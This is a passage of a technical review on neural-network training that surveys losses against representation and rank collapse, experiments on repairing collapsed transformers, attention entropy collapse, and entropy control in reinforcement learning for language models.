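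SIGReg takes little compute and adds one main weight to tune. The compute grows in proportion to the batch size, the dimension and the number of lines. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that the isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution for minimising prediction error on later tasks. Their argument is about representations that must serve a broad family of tasks, rather than networks trained for one known task.

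### Dispersion losses: pushing vectors apart

Dispersion losses act on pairs of vectors. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, used the angle $\theta_{ij}$ between the hidden states of tokens $i$ and $j$ in the same text:

$$R_{\text{disp}} = \log \sum_{i \neq j} \exp\Big(-\frac{\theta_{ij}}{\pi\tau}\Big)$$

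Close pairs contribute most to the sum, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much more they contribute than distant pairs. At Liu and colleagues' default of $\tau = 1$, a pair pointing the same way contributes only 2.7 times as much as one pointing in opposite directions, so the loss pushes on nearly all pairs. The loss is lowest when the directions are spread evenly over a sphere, and it doesn't constrain the lengths. Unlike VICReg and SIGReg, which usually compare different inputs, this loss compares tokens within one input, so it works against oversmoothing.

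The number of token pairs grows with the square of the text length, but computing the loss on a sample of the tokens is enough. In Liu and colleagues' shorter experiments, adding the loss made training take 3 to 5% longer.

They also tried a version that increases the distances between vectors instead of the angles. A network can lower such a loss just by making its vectors longer, so they added a penalty on length, but the balance between the two terms was fragile. When they continued training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, the average benchmark score was 54.57 with ordinary training and 46.22 with this version.

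In *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion*, Tokarchuk, Nachesa and colleagues (2026) used a sliced loss, which does not compare vectors in pairs. It projects the vectors onto random planes and treats their directions in each plane as points on a circle, where perfectly even spacing is easy to compute. The loss is the average distance from that spacing.

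The simplest pairwise loss is the average cosine similarity. Because this measure depends strongly on the mean, a network can minimise the loss by centring its hidden states, without changing how many directions they vary in. Rudman and Eickhoff observed this in three language models. The loss shifted the mean, mostly in one dimension, while isotropy stayed between 0.004 and 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

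Liu and colleagues' loss depends on every angle, so centring alone does not minimise it. However, their evidence that the loss reduced crowding also consists of cosine similarities, and centring could account for part of the change in those similarities.

### When the main loss permits collapse

Tokarchuk and colleagues tested a translation model whose main loss has a trivial solution. An ordinary translation model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. A continuous-output model produces a vector $H$ instead, and training brings it close to the embedding $E$ of the correct token, meaning the vector that the model stores for that token:

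$$L = 1 - \cos(E, H)$$

If training can also change the embeddings, the model can reach zero loss by making them all identical. The German-to-English model collapsed this way and scored 0.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. With the sliced dispersion loss on the embeddings, it scored 33.2.

That is a very large effect for an auxiliary loss, but a simpler remedy, keeping random embeddings fixed during training, worked equally well, scoring 33.9. The best score, 36.6, came from fixed embeddings taken from an ordinary translation model trained with dispersion. In that case, the dispersion loss helped produce good embeddings, and freezing them prevented the collapse.

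The robot controllers described in the first section also collapse without a safeguard, to an effective rank near 1. Their visual network learns from two signals: predicting its own future hidden states, which permits collapse, and choosing the right action, which does so less readily. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by blocking the gradient of the action loss before it reached the visual representation. They then added VISReg, a relative of SIGReg with the same Gaussian target, to controllers that already had a slowly updated encoder. Success is on the altered versions of the tasks:

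| Action gradient | Added term | Effective rank | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | none | 69.6 | 16.25% |
| Blocked | VISReg | 63.9 | 25.30% |
| Allowed | none | 76.8 | 30.43% |
| Allowed | VISReg | 46.5 | 24.92% |

VISReg helped when prediction alone shaped the representation and hurt when the action loss shaped it too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian target is a useful default when there is no task signal but can conflict with one. Although VISReg is meant to spread representations out, effective rank fell in both comparisons. It would have been a poor guide to success, which rose in one comparison and fell in the other.

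These controllers had another problem that no measure of overall spread detects. Zhao and colleagues divided the variance of the hidden states into differences between scenes and changes over time within a scene. In the controllers with the slowly updated encoder, the share from changes over time shrank quickly during training. The future is easier to predict if the representation leaves out whatever moves. SIGReg does not prevent this, because hidden states that encode only the static background can still follow a perfect Gaussian across scenes. The predictor can then copy the current state to predict the next one without error.

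Weighting errors about change twice as heavily as errors about static content raised success from 30.43% to 35.50%. Ignoring the image patches that barely changed raised it to 36.90%.

Dinh and Vo raise a related objection for text. SIGReg constrains the distribution of hidden states over all inputs, but not the distribution of plausible completions for a given context. The hidden states for "coffee" and "tea" could move close together while the overall distribution stayed Gaussian.

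### Language models

Next-token prediction discourages complete collapse, since a collapsed model has a high loss. Liu and colleagues' measurements on checkpoints of Olmo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, are consistent with this. They tracked how much the token representations of a text converge in direction from layer to layer. The convergence was strongest before training began, and ordinary training reversed it.

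They argue for an added loss on the grounds that small models show more of this convergence than large ones. They trained four small models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward layers, and the wider ones showed less of it. The dispersion loss tests whether convergence limits small models or merely accompanies small size.

The researchers first continued the training of four existing models for 200 million tokens. They averaged scores over ten benchmarks and three runs:

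| Model | Ordinary training | With dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 38.55 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.57 | 55.68 |

The gains are small but consistent, and on GPT-2 they persisted at every loss weight from 0.01 to 1. But periodically resetting the token embeddings, with no dispersion term, reached 35.36 on GPT-2 and 46.79 on Qwen3-0.6B. Part of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing an already trained model.

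They then trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens. The average score across ten tasks rose by 1.17 points, from 34.84 to 36.01. Six tasks improved and four got worse, including WinoGrande, a test of common sense, which fell by 3.5 points. TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, rose by 7.4 points, while the average gain on the other nine tasks was about half a point.

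The comparison uses one run of each kind. On eight of the ten tasks, both scores are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with tests of 200 questions. With 200 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so many of the individual changes could be noise.

Tokarchuk and colleagues also added dispersion to ordinary translation models, where the result depended on which vectors they spread. These are BLEU scores for the larger of their two models on two test sets per direction:

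| Dispersion applied to | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 41.9 / 31.7 | 43.0 / 39.3 |
| token embeddings | 42.6 / 32.6 | 43.2 / 39.2 |
| final hidden states | 41.6 / 31.7 | 42.5 / 39.0 |

Spreading the embeddings helped most with rare words. For tokens that occurred fewer than 100 times, the ordinary English-to-German model had an accuracy score of zero, while the model with dispersion produced some of them correctly. Rare tokens have few training examples, so next-token prediction does little to keep their embeddings apart. The final hidden states had shown no clear sign of collapse, and spreading them gave no benefit. Spreading the embeddings also made the final hidden states less varied.

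Continuous diffusion language models are an intermediate case. They generate the embeddings of a block of text by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The denoising part of their loss would be zero if all the embeddings were identical, but another part requires the model to recover the actual tokens. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, found that the embeddings partly collapsed, with five directions holding more than 90% of the variance in a 16-dimensional space.

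Yang and colleagues added a loss that pushes the embeddings toward an even spread on a sphere, and another that repels very close pairs. They report average scores on six mathematics and coding benchmarks:

| Model and generation method | Without the losses | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 256 steps | 64.3 | 65.6 |
| 3 billion parameters, 32 steps | 60.5 | 63.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, 256 steps | 69.7 | 71.2 |
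| 8 billion parameters, 32 steps | 66.7 | 70.2 |

The gains were larger with fewer steps. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that crowded embeddings turn small numerical errors into wrong tokens, since using fewer steps leaves larger errors. The researchers also made other minor changes to training, so the losses may not explain the whole gain. The same networks can generate text one token at a time without diffusion, and in that mode the average fell from 65.5 to 62.9 for the smaller model and rose from 66.5 to 67.5 for the larger.

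### When fewer directions work better

Rudman and Eickhoff used I-STAR to fine-tune BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine standard tasks, with values of $\lambda$ from −5 to 5. Performance tended to fall when they raised isotropy and improve when they reduced it. With the best negative $\lambda$, average performance beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, tied in one and was worse in five.

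Most of the gains were below one point. The researchers also searched over several settings that ordinary fine-tuning does not have, which gives I-STAR an advantage even if the loss does nothing. The trend across values of $\lambda$ is better evidence than the best scores, but the trend was strong on some tasks and weak on others.

There is good reason to expect this trend, since six of the nine tasks have two classes. The ideal hidden states for a two-class task form two tight clusters, with nearly all their variance along the line between them. Isotropic hidden states would need equal variance in hundreds of other directions, none of which helps to separate the classes. Rudman and Eickhoff caution that fine-tuning involves large changes in few steps, and that training from scratch with an isotropy loss might give different results.

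*Sub-JEPA* studies world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action so that a planner can choose among actions. These models can collapse, so they need a safeguard. *Sub-JEPA* builds on LeWorldModel, which applies SIGReg to 192-dimensional hidden states. Zhao, Nie and colleagues argued that simple environments have far fewer than 192 degrees of freedom, and that full isotropy fills the remaining dimensions with useless variation.

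Their alternative projects the hidden states onto $K$ fixed random subspaces, each with $192/K$ dimensions, and applies SIGReg inside each one:

$$R_{\text{sub}} = \frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T\big(\{u_m^\top P_k z_n\}_n\big)$$

Here $P_k$ is the projection onto subspace $k$. With $K = 32$, each subspace has six dimensions and its covariance matrix has 21 distinct entries. The loss therefore fixes 672 combinations of the full covariance matrix's 18,528 distinct entries. It leaves most correlations between subspaces unconstrained, so the hidden states can concentrate in fewer directions.

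The table gives the percentage of planning tasks that each method solved:

| Method | Added loss | Two-Room | Reacher | PushT | OGB-Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | VICReg | 97.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| LeWorldModel | SIGReg | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 67.3 |
| Sub-JEPA | SIGReg in subspaces | 95.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 76.3 |

Sub-JEPA had a lower effective rank than LeWorldModel in all four environments. Rank dropped most in Two-Room, a two-dimensional navigation task, and OGB-Cube, where robots handle objects in three dimensions. Planning also improved most in these two environments. But four environments are a small sample for a correlation, and the gain on Reacher is well within the variation between runs. PLDM, which uses VICReg as its added loss, also did best on Two-Room. VICReg has a looser minimum than SIGReg, but PLDM differs from the other two methods in other ways too.

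Sub-JEPA's projections have to stay fixed. When Zhao, Nie and colleagues let training adjust them, the success rate on PushT, a block-pushing task, fell from 89% to 57%. They attribute the drop to the encoder and the projections adapting to each other in ways that weakened the penalty.

### What separates the cases

In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried one spreading loss on several tasks, and its effects varied by task. In their system, a second network reads a language model's internal state and writes up to 16 extra vectors, which the language model takes as input before it answers. They hoped that different vectors would hold different steps of reasoning. After large-scale training on web text, the vectors were nearly redundant, with the main directions of one vector's variation capturing, on average, 98.7%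 of another's.

The researchers added a loss on the squared cosine between each pair of the $n$ extra vectors, scaled to length 1:

$$R_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} (z_i^\top z_j)^2$$

The loss reaches zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other, which is easy to achieve with 16 vectors in hundreds of dimensions. It takes negligible computation because there are only 120 pairs.

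On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the loss raised accuracy with 16 vectors from 51.1% to 62.6%. Adding vectors kept improving accuracy when the loss was used, whereas going from eight to 16 without it reduced accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy stayed near 30% regardless of the loss weight. On general web text, prediction got steadily worse as the weight increased.

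Two conditions explain much of this variation. The first is whether the main loss would rise if the vectors merged. In continuous-output translation, merging the embeddings brings the loss to zero, and dispersion raised BLEU from 0.0 to 33.2. In ordinary language models, merging the hidden states would raise the loss, and the gains from dispersion were around a point. This condition can vary between parts of one model. Merging the embeddings of two rare words barely raises a translation model's loss, and next-token prediction doesn't directly require Coda-Forno and colleagues' extra vectors to differ.

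The other condition is how many directions the task can use. Countdown requires searching many combinations, so separate vectors could plausibly hold separate partial attempts. A two-class task needs only one direction, and navigating two rooms needs only a few. On these tasks, a loss that enforces full isotropy adds variance they can't use, even where some protection against collapse is necessary.

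This account came after the results, and it does not clearly explain why the gain on Countdown did not appear on GSM8K. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that their GSM8K training already grouped the vectors by reasoning step. The studies also differ in model size, training stage and the vectors they spread, so other explanations remain possible. The comparison between controllers with and without the action gradient is the cleanest test, because Zhao and colleagues changed only which losses shaped the representation.

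The number of directions a task can use is also hard to know in advance. In *Sub-JEPA*, 32 subspaces worked best on Two-Room and OGB-Cube, but on PushT, success was 89% with 16 subspaces and 28% with 32. Zhao, Nie and colleagues suspect that with 32 subspaces, each had too few dimensions (six) to give a reliable signal on PushT. They chose the number for each environment by measuring planning success on held-out data.

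## Whether an added loss can repair a collapsed network

Most of the losses above acted from the start of training or on a model that still worked, so experiments with them tested whether an added loss can prevent collapse. Repairing a collapsed network may be harder, because the loss's gradient must pass backwards through the layers to reach the weights, and collapsed layers may barely transmit it. Hofmann and Mäder designed their experiments to find out whether a failed repair fails because the corrective gradient is too small or because it doesn't reach the weights that must change.

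### Two losses on the same statistic

They wrote two losses on the stable rank of the token representations within a text: a penalty and the floor from the first section, which they call a hinge. Stable rank is 1 when all the tokens vary along a single line. Let $Q = \sqrt{\text{stable rank} - 1}$, which is zero at that point and has the healthy value $s_0$, and let $d$ be the width of the hidden states:

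$$R_{\text{penalty}} = 1 - \frac{Q^2}{d-1} \qquad R_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\ s_0 - Q)$$

Both losses fall as $Q$ rises, but the penalty's gradient vanishes as $Q$ approaches zero, because the slope of $Q^2$ is $2Q$. The hinge has the same slope everywhere below $s_0$. In healthy networks $Q$ was about 2.6, so at $Q = 0.01$ the penalty's slope is about 1/260 of its healthy value. When Hofmann and Mäder moved a synthetic set of hidden states toward a single line, the penalty's gradient fell from $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ to $3.5 \times 10^{-8}$, while the hinge's stayed at 0.022.

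### Collapsing small transformers on purpose

Hofmann and Mäder trained language models with 12 or 24 blocks (about 9 and 11 million parameters). A transformer block adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward layers to its input, and the direct route for the input is called the skip connection. The researchers multiplied this route by a number $\alpha$:

$$x \leftarrow \alpha x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x)) \qquad x \leftarrow \alpha x + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x))$$

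Here LN rescales each token's hidden state to a standard size. $\alpha$ stayed at 1 for 1,500 steps and then fell to 0.02 by step 3,000. Each token then kept so little of its own representation that repeated attention averaging made the tokens nearly identical. The threshold was sharp, since every 12-block network kept its rank at $\alpha = 0.03$.

The experiment started from 18 saved copies of collapsed networks, eight from the main study and ten from a replication. Copies of each were trained for another 4,000 steps under different treatments. A copy counted as recovered when the stable rank of its last block reached half the healthy value.

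None of the added losses restored the rank in any of the 18 networks. These losses were the penalty and the hinge, each at two strengths, and a loss on the cosine similarity between tokens. In the main study, the penalty's gradient was 0.3% as large as the task gradient, while the hinge's was about 9% as large, or 31% at the higher strength. Training capped the total size of the gradient, which might have weakened the added terms. But no network recovered in 32 attempts that exempted these terms from the cap, with the hinge at up to ten times its original strength.

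### Where the gradients arrived

The researchers then measured the gradient on each block's attention weights. These are typical values for the 12-block networks:

| Gradient | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss, healthy network | about 0.07 | about 0.07 |
| Task loss, collapsed network | 0.00000001 | 0.008 |
| Hinge, collapsed network | 0.34 | 0.0006 |

The task gradient shrank on its way from the output to the first block. Each skip connection multiplies the gradient by the same $\alpha$ it uses in the forward pass, so at $\alpha = 0.02$ the two skip connections in a block together transmit only 0.0004 of it. Some gradient also passes through the attention and feed-forward layers.

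Little of the gradient that did arrive reached the query and key weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. In 17 of the 18 networks, these weights received a gradient below $10^{-6}$ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. If the tokens are identical, attention gives the same average however it weights them, so changing the query and key weights has no effect on the loss.

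The hinge acted on every block, but it could only amplify differences still present in a block's input. It had a strong effect on the first block, which receives the varied token embeddings, and little effect on blocks near the output, which receive almost identical tokens. By the end of training with the hinge, stable rank was 8 to 9 in the first block but 1.6 to 2.7 in the middle one.

### Restoring the skip connection

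Gradually raising $\alpha$ back to 1 recovered the rank in all 18 networks. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 at once instead increased the gradient on the query and key weights by a factor of about ten million or more in every block, before any weight had changed. Only four of the 18 networks met the recovery threshold at that point, so most of the recovery came from the training that followed.

Recovery showed hysteresis, meaning that whether a network was collapsed depended on its history as well as the current value of $\alpha$. The networks collapsed when $\alpha$ was lowered to between 0.02 and 0.03, but when it was raised again they recovered only at values between 0.25 and 1.00, at least 12 times the value at which each had collapsed. None had collapsed at $\alpha = 0.1$ when $\alpha$ was being lowered, yet only seven of 18 collapsed networks recovered when it was set directly to 0.1. At 0.3,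 16 recovered.

Waiting also made recovery less likely. This table combines the main study and the replication, with $\alpha$ set to 0.3 after a delay:

| Extra steps spent collapsed | 12 blocks, recovered | 24 blocks, recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 10 |
| 500 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| 1,500 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Hofmann and Mäder could not identify what changed during the wait. How evenly attention spread over the tokens stayed the same.

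Recovering the rank did not fully restore performance. All 42 copies that regained their rank after the skip connection was restored finished with a higher loss than a healthy network at the same step. The gap ranged from 0.21 to 0.56 nats, with a median of 0.44. A gap of 0.44 nats means that the correct next token received about 36% less probability, on a geometric average. Lost training time may explain part of the gap, but an engineer who watched only stable rank would have concluded that the networks were repaired.

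### A collapse that healed without treatment

Networks that collapsed after a burst of high learning rate, by contrast, could recover their rank without treatment. Hofmann and Mäder took eight healthy 24-block networks, left the skip connection intact and multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. Stable rank fell below the collapse threshold within ten steps, but the query and key weights still received a gradient of about 0.0002 to 0.0007. All eight networks regained their rank after 1,110 to 3,540 steps. They still finished 0.86 to 1.04 nats worse than copies trained without the burst, so restoring the checkpoint from before the burst would have been much better. After a 32-fold burst, rank rose steadily but did not reach the recovery threshold in time.

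These results support the view that the gradient must reach the right weights, but measuring that gradient predicted recovery no better than measuring the collapsed network's excess loss, which is simpler. In the replication, each measure correctly predicted eight of ten outcomes at $\alpha = 0.1$. Among the networks that recovered from the 16-fold burst, excess loss predicted the recovery time, but the gradient did not.

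The comparison between treatments was also uneven. Every added loss was tested with $\alpha$ still at 0.02, while restoring the skip connection removed the cause of the collapse. An added loss might help once the skip connection is partly restored, for example at $\alpha = 0.1$, where most networks stayed collapsed. Hofmann and Mäder do not claim that added losses can never repair rank collapse. Their networks were small, they used one source of training data, and they could not produce a lasting collapse with the skip connection intact.

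Wang and colleagues observed a collapse in a 48-layer model with about 180 million parameters. Their Post-Norm design rescales the hidden state after adding the skip connection. During the backward pass, this step divides the whole gradient by the hidden state's size before rescaling, and that size grew sharply at collapse. These reductions compound across layers. If each of the 96 rescaling steps in a 48-layer network kept 90% of the gradient, only 0.004% would reach the first layer. In the run they examined most closely, gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude within about ten training steps. The loss in collapsed runs then stayed near the token-frequency level. They did not try to repair these networks with an added loss.

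### When the main loss pulls harder

An added loss can also be too weak even when its gradient reaches the weights. Giakoumoglou and colleagues give this explanation for the low effective rank of one image network they trained on agreement between views, patch prediction and SIGReg, the loss that pushes representations toward a Gaussian. The rank settled at 9.4, and a linear classifier on the network's hidden states reached 49.2% accuracy. When they used a contrastive loss instead of plain agreement, the effective rank was 87.5 and the accuracy was 55.0%.

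SIGReg had a weight of 0.05 in both runs, compared with 1.0 for the agreement loss and 0.1 for the contrastive loss. Its relative weight was therefore ten times smaller in the run with the agreement loss, which had the low rank. Raising SIGReg's weight increased the effective rank but reduced accuracy.

SIGReg penalises a constant network, but its gradient may not separate the outputs. It treats all outputs alike, so identical outputs receive the same gradient and stay identical. When outputs are nearly identical, the part of the gradient that separates them is proportional to their remaining spread. In this respect SIGReg resembles the vanishing penalty, whereas the square root in VICReg's variance term gives that term a bounded gradient like the hinge's. SIGReg can still prevent collapse, because the gradient of the agreement loss shrinks at the same rate, but whether it does depends on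 the relative weights of the two losses.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured the gradients of the agreement and prediction losses but not of SIGReg. They also list an effective rank of 164.5 for the same network without SIGReg in their results table, but describe that network in the text as having collapsed to a low rank. If the table is right, adding SIGReg lowered the rank, which a weak push against collapse can't fully explain. Accuracy did rise with SIGReg, from 38.7% to 49.2%.

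In another of their runs, a network collapsed early in training and then recovered, reaching an effective rank of 89.9 and 55.9% accuracy. They credit SIGReg for the recovery, but they also trained this network with a contrastive loss, which may have contributed.

### Attention entropy collapse

In attention entropy collapse, each token draws on very few others, and gradients are often too large. This is partly why Zhai and colleagues distinguish it from rank collapse, where gradients tend to vanish.

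They traced low attention entropy to large query and key weights. Let $\sigma$ be the largest factor by which these weights can stretch a vector, multiplied by a measure of the input's size. For $T$ tokens, the lowest possible attention entropy shrinks roughly as $T\sigma e^{-\sigma}$, so doubling $\sigma$ from 10 to 20 lowers it about 11,000-fold. Their 2023 remedy, σReparam, changes the architecture and adds nothing to the loss. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

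$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. The network can still learn large weights, but only by changing $\gamma$, which grows more smoothly.

An image transformer diverged in seven of eight training configurations without σReparam and in none with it. Fixing the stretch factor instead of learning it cut accuracy from 81.9% to 69.8%, so holding this statistic constant was much worse than controlling how quickly it changed.

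An added loss can also prevent this collapse. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to estimate the future reward of robot actions. On one group of tasks, enlarging the network from 0.4 to 26 million parameters reduced attention entropy and cut the success rate from 46% to 6%. They added the term $-w_\ell H_\ell$ to the loss for each layer $\ell$, where $H_\ell$ is the layer's attention entropy. The weight $w_\ell$ rises while entropy is below a target and falls while it is above. Because $w_\ell$ is always positive, the term never pushes entropy down and acts as a soft floor. With this term and a small change to the inputs, performance improved by 43% from the smallest to the largest network. In the largest network, removing the term hurt performance substantially, and an entropy bonus with a fixed weight worked less well than the adjustable one.

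Entropy is a poor choice for repairing a complete collapse because its gradient nearly vanishes there. Suppose a token attends to two others whose attention scores differ by $\Delta$. The entropy's slope with respect to $\Delta$ has magnitude 0.21 at $\Delta = 2$ but only 0.00000004 at $\Delta = 20$. Hofmann and Mäder report that in a companion study, a loss with a bounded gradient repaired established attention entropy collapse, but they did not measure where its gradient arrived.

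Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, intervened after attention scores had begun to run away but before training failed. Rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic caused the runaway in their GPT-2 models. A monitor triggered the intervention when a measure of the largest attention scores passed 30. They compared several actions at the same step, in four runs each:

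| Action | Runs rescued |
|---|---|
| Normalise the size of query and key vectors | 4 of 4 |
| Shrink query and key vectors only when they are too large | 4 of 4 |
| Cap each attention score $s$ at $30\tanh(s/30)$ | 4 of 4 |
| Apply the same cap but leave the gradient undamped | 0 of 4 |
| No action | 0 of 4 |

The two versions of the cap compute the same attention scores from the same weights and differ only in the backward pass. At a score of 90, the ordinary cap reduces the gradient to about 1% of its uncapped size. The version without this reduction did not save the network. In separate tests, cutting the learning rate tenfold also failed, as did returning to a checkpoint saved after the runaway had begun.

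## Output entropy as a training target

Reinforcement learning tends to lower a language model's output entropy, its uncertainty about the next token, sometimes so far that the model stops trying new approaches. Researchers have countered this with entropy bonuses, feedback controllers and changes to the update rule. Most of these methods control entropy, but their effect on accuracy is smaller and less consistent.

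### What token-level entropy measures

Let $\pi_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$ of an answer with $L$ tokens. The entropy at that position, and its average over the answer, are

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_t(v) \ln \pi_t(v) \qquad \bar H = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t$$

Average per-token entropy can be a poor measure of how much whole answers vary. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and makes only one choice, between algebra and geometry, at equal odds. Its average entropy is 0.69/1,000, or about 0.0007 nats, although it produces two different solutions. A second model always uses algebra but picks between two equally likely synonyms at every tenth token. Its average entropy is 100 times as high, but all its solutions use the same argument.

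In ordinary training, output entropy and response diversity still tend to move together. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports a strong positive correlation between them in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics.

Entropy also differs from calibrated uncertainty, which depends on how often the model is right. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers has an entropy of 0.69 nats whether each is right half the time or the first is always right. The same study trained models with entropy coefficients from −0.001, which rewards low entropy, to 0.002, which rewards high entropy. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them. This effect was strongest at −0.001 and weakest at 0.002, so rewarding high entropy reduced overconfidence in these runs.

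### Label smoothing, entropy bonuses and entropy targets

In supervised training, entropy control is used to limit overconfidence. A classifier trained with one correct label per example can keep lowering its loss by pushing that label's probability toward 1. Label smoothing changes the target so that, with $K$ classes, the correct class gets $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$ and every other class gets $\varepsilon/K$. The confidence penalty keeps the original target and subtracts a multiple of the output entropy from the loss.

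Label smoothing implicitly sets a target for output entropy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a classifier that matches its targets exactly has an entropy of 0.50 nats with ten classes and 1.01 nats with 1,000, because the same tenth of the probability is spread over more classes.

In reinforcement learning, an entropy bonus adds $\beta H$ to the objective so that the model keeps trying alternatives. PPO, a widely used algorithm from 2017, includes such a bonus. Soft Actor-Critic, a 2018 algorithm for robot control, sets a minimum entropy $H_0$ instead of a fixed weight. As Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Regularizing Activation*, describe it, the algorithm solves

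$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[H] \ge H_0$$

where $J$ is the expected reward. The weight on entropy rises while entropy is below $H_0$ and falls while it is above.

### Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Many language models learn reasoning through GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and a program scores each as right or wrong. The advantage $A$ of an answer is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in answers with a negative one.

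Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derived how one small update changes entropy. If adjusting one token's probability doesn't interfere with the updates for other tokens, then

$$\Delta H \propto -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\pi(a)\,A(a)\,\big(\ln\pi(a) - \mathbb{E}[\ln\pi]\big)\Big]$$

Entropy falls when likely tokens have positive advantages or unlikely ones have negative advantages. Suppose a model picks the right method with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. If the advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, they are 0.2 and −0.8. Each method contributes about 0.035 to the expectation, so entropy falls. If the rare method is the right one, both contributions change sign and entropy rises until that method becomes the more likely one. Trained models usually favour correct answers already, so the first case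 is more common.

Sampling reinforces the effect because likely tokens appear more often in the answers that earn a reward. To isolate this effect, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens with non-negative advantages and another only on tokens with non-positive advantages. Entropy was 0.015 nats in the first copy and 0.88 in the second, compared with 0.018 under ordinary GRPO.

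Reusing each batch of answers speeds up the decline in entropy. With one update per batch, entropy was 0.118 nats. With four updates, it was 0.018, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 44.1% to 45.0%. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 74.4% to 71.3%.

GRPO's clipping rule also affects entropy. It stops pushing a token's probability further once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a set interval, typically 0.8 to 1.2. A token at 0.01 can rise to only about 0.012 per batch, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Clip-Higher, a common modification, raises the upper limit to 1.28 so that the probabilities of rare tokens can rise faster.

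Rounding can determine whether entropy rises or falls. Petrenko and colleagues show that storing log-probabilities in bfloat16, a low-precision number format, makes the computed ratio too high on average. Useful rare tokens then hit the upper limit early, while bad tokens have more room to fall. In one setting, the entropy of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Higher collapsed, but it rose when they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format. They suggest that some published collapses were artefacts of numerical precision.

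### Why a fixed bonus is hard to set

In *Magistral*, the paper on Mistral's first reasoning model, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) list the entropy bonus among the approaches that failed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two datasets with the same bonus coefficient. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the data was only mathematics, and rose excessively when it also included code.

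Raising the clipping limit worked better on both datasets, maintaining entropy on mathematics and letting it decline on the mixture. The team used this method for its large model and adjusted the upper limit by hand between 1.26 and 1.28 to keep entropy stable. They used 1.3 for a smaller model that had first trained on example solutions and started with far lower entropy. The comparison between the bonus and clipping covers only entropy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the unstable runs lost.

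The best coefficient for an entropy bonus also depends on how hard the questions are. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics and on competition problems. A larger coefficient improved accuracy on the competition problems but reduced it on the school problems. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both, and the answers became much longer.

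Verma had the same difficulty with the search agent from the first section, whose entropy collapsed during training. A small entropy bonus failed to stop the decline, and a large one made the output incoherent. Verma argues that no constant bonus works throughout training, because the reward's downward pressure on entropy changes.

GRPO is another reason to expect runaway entropy. When the output becomes so random that every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the reward provides no gradient on that question and nothing opposes the entropy bonus.

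### A target tied to the starting entropy

Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with a feedback rule, Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER). It measures entropy $H_0$ at the first training step and sets the target to a fraction $\tau$ of it:

$$H^\star = \tau H_0 \qquad \alpha_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \alpha_t + \eta\,\operatorname{sgn}(H^\star - H_t)\big)$$

If entropy starts at 0.5 nats and $\tau = 0.4$, the target is 0.2 nats. After each iteration, the coefficient $\alpha$ rises by a fixed step $\eta$ if entropy is below the target and falls by $\eta$ if it is above. Because $\alpha$ can't go below zero, the rule is a soft floor, like the one Dong and colleagues put on attention entropy. The rule can also overshoot, because after many iterations below the target, $\alpha$ needs many steps to come back down.

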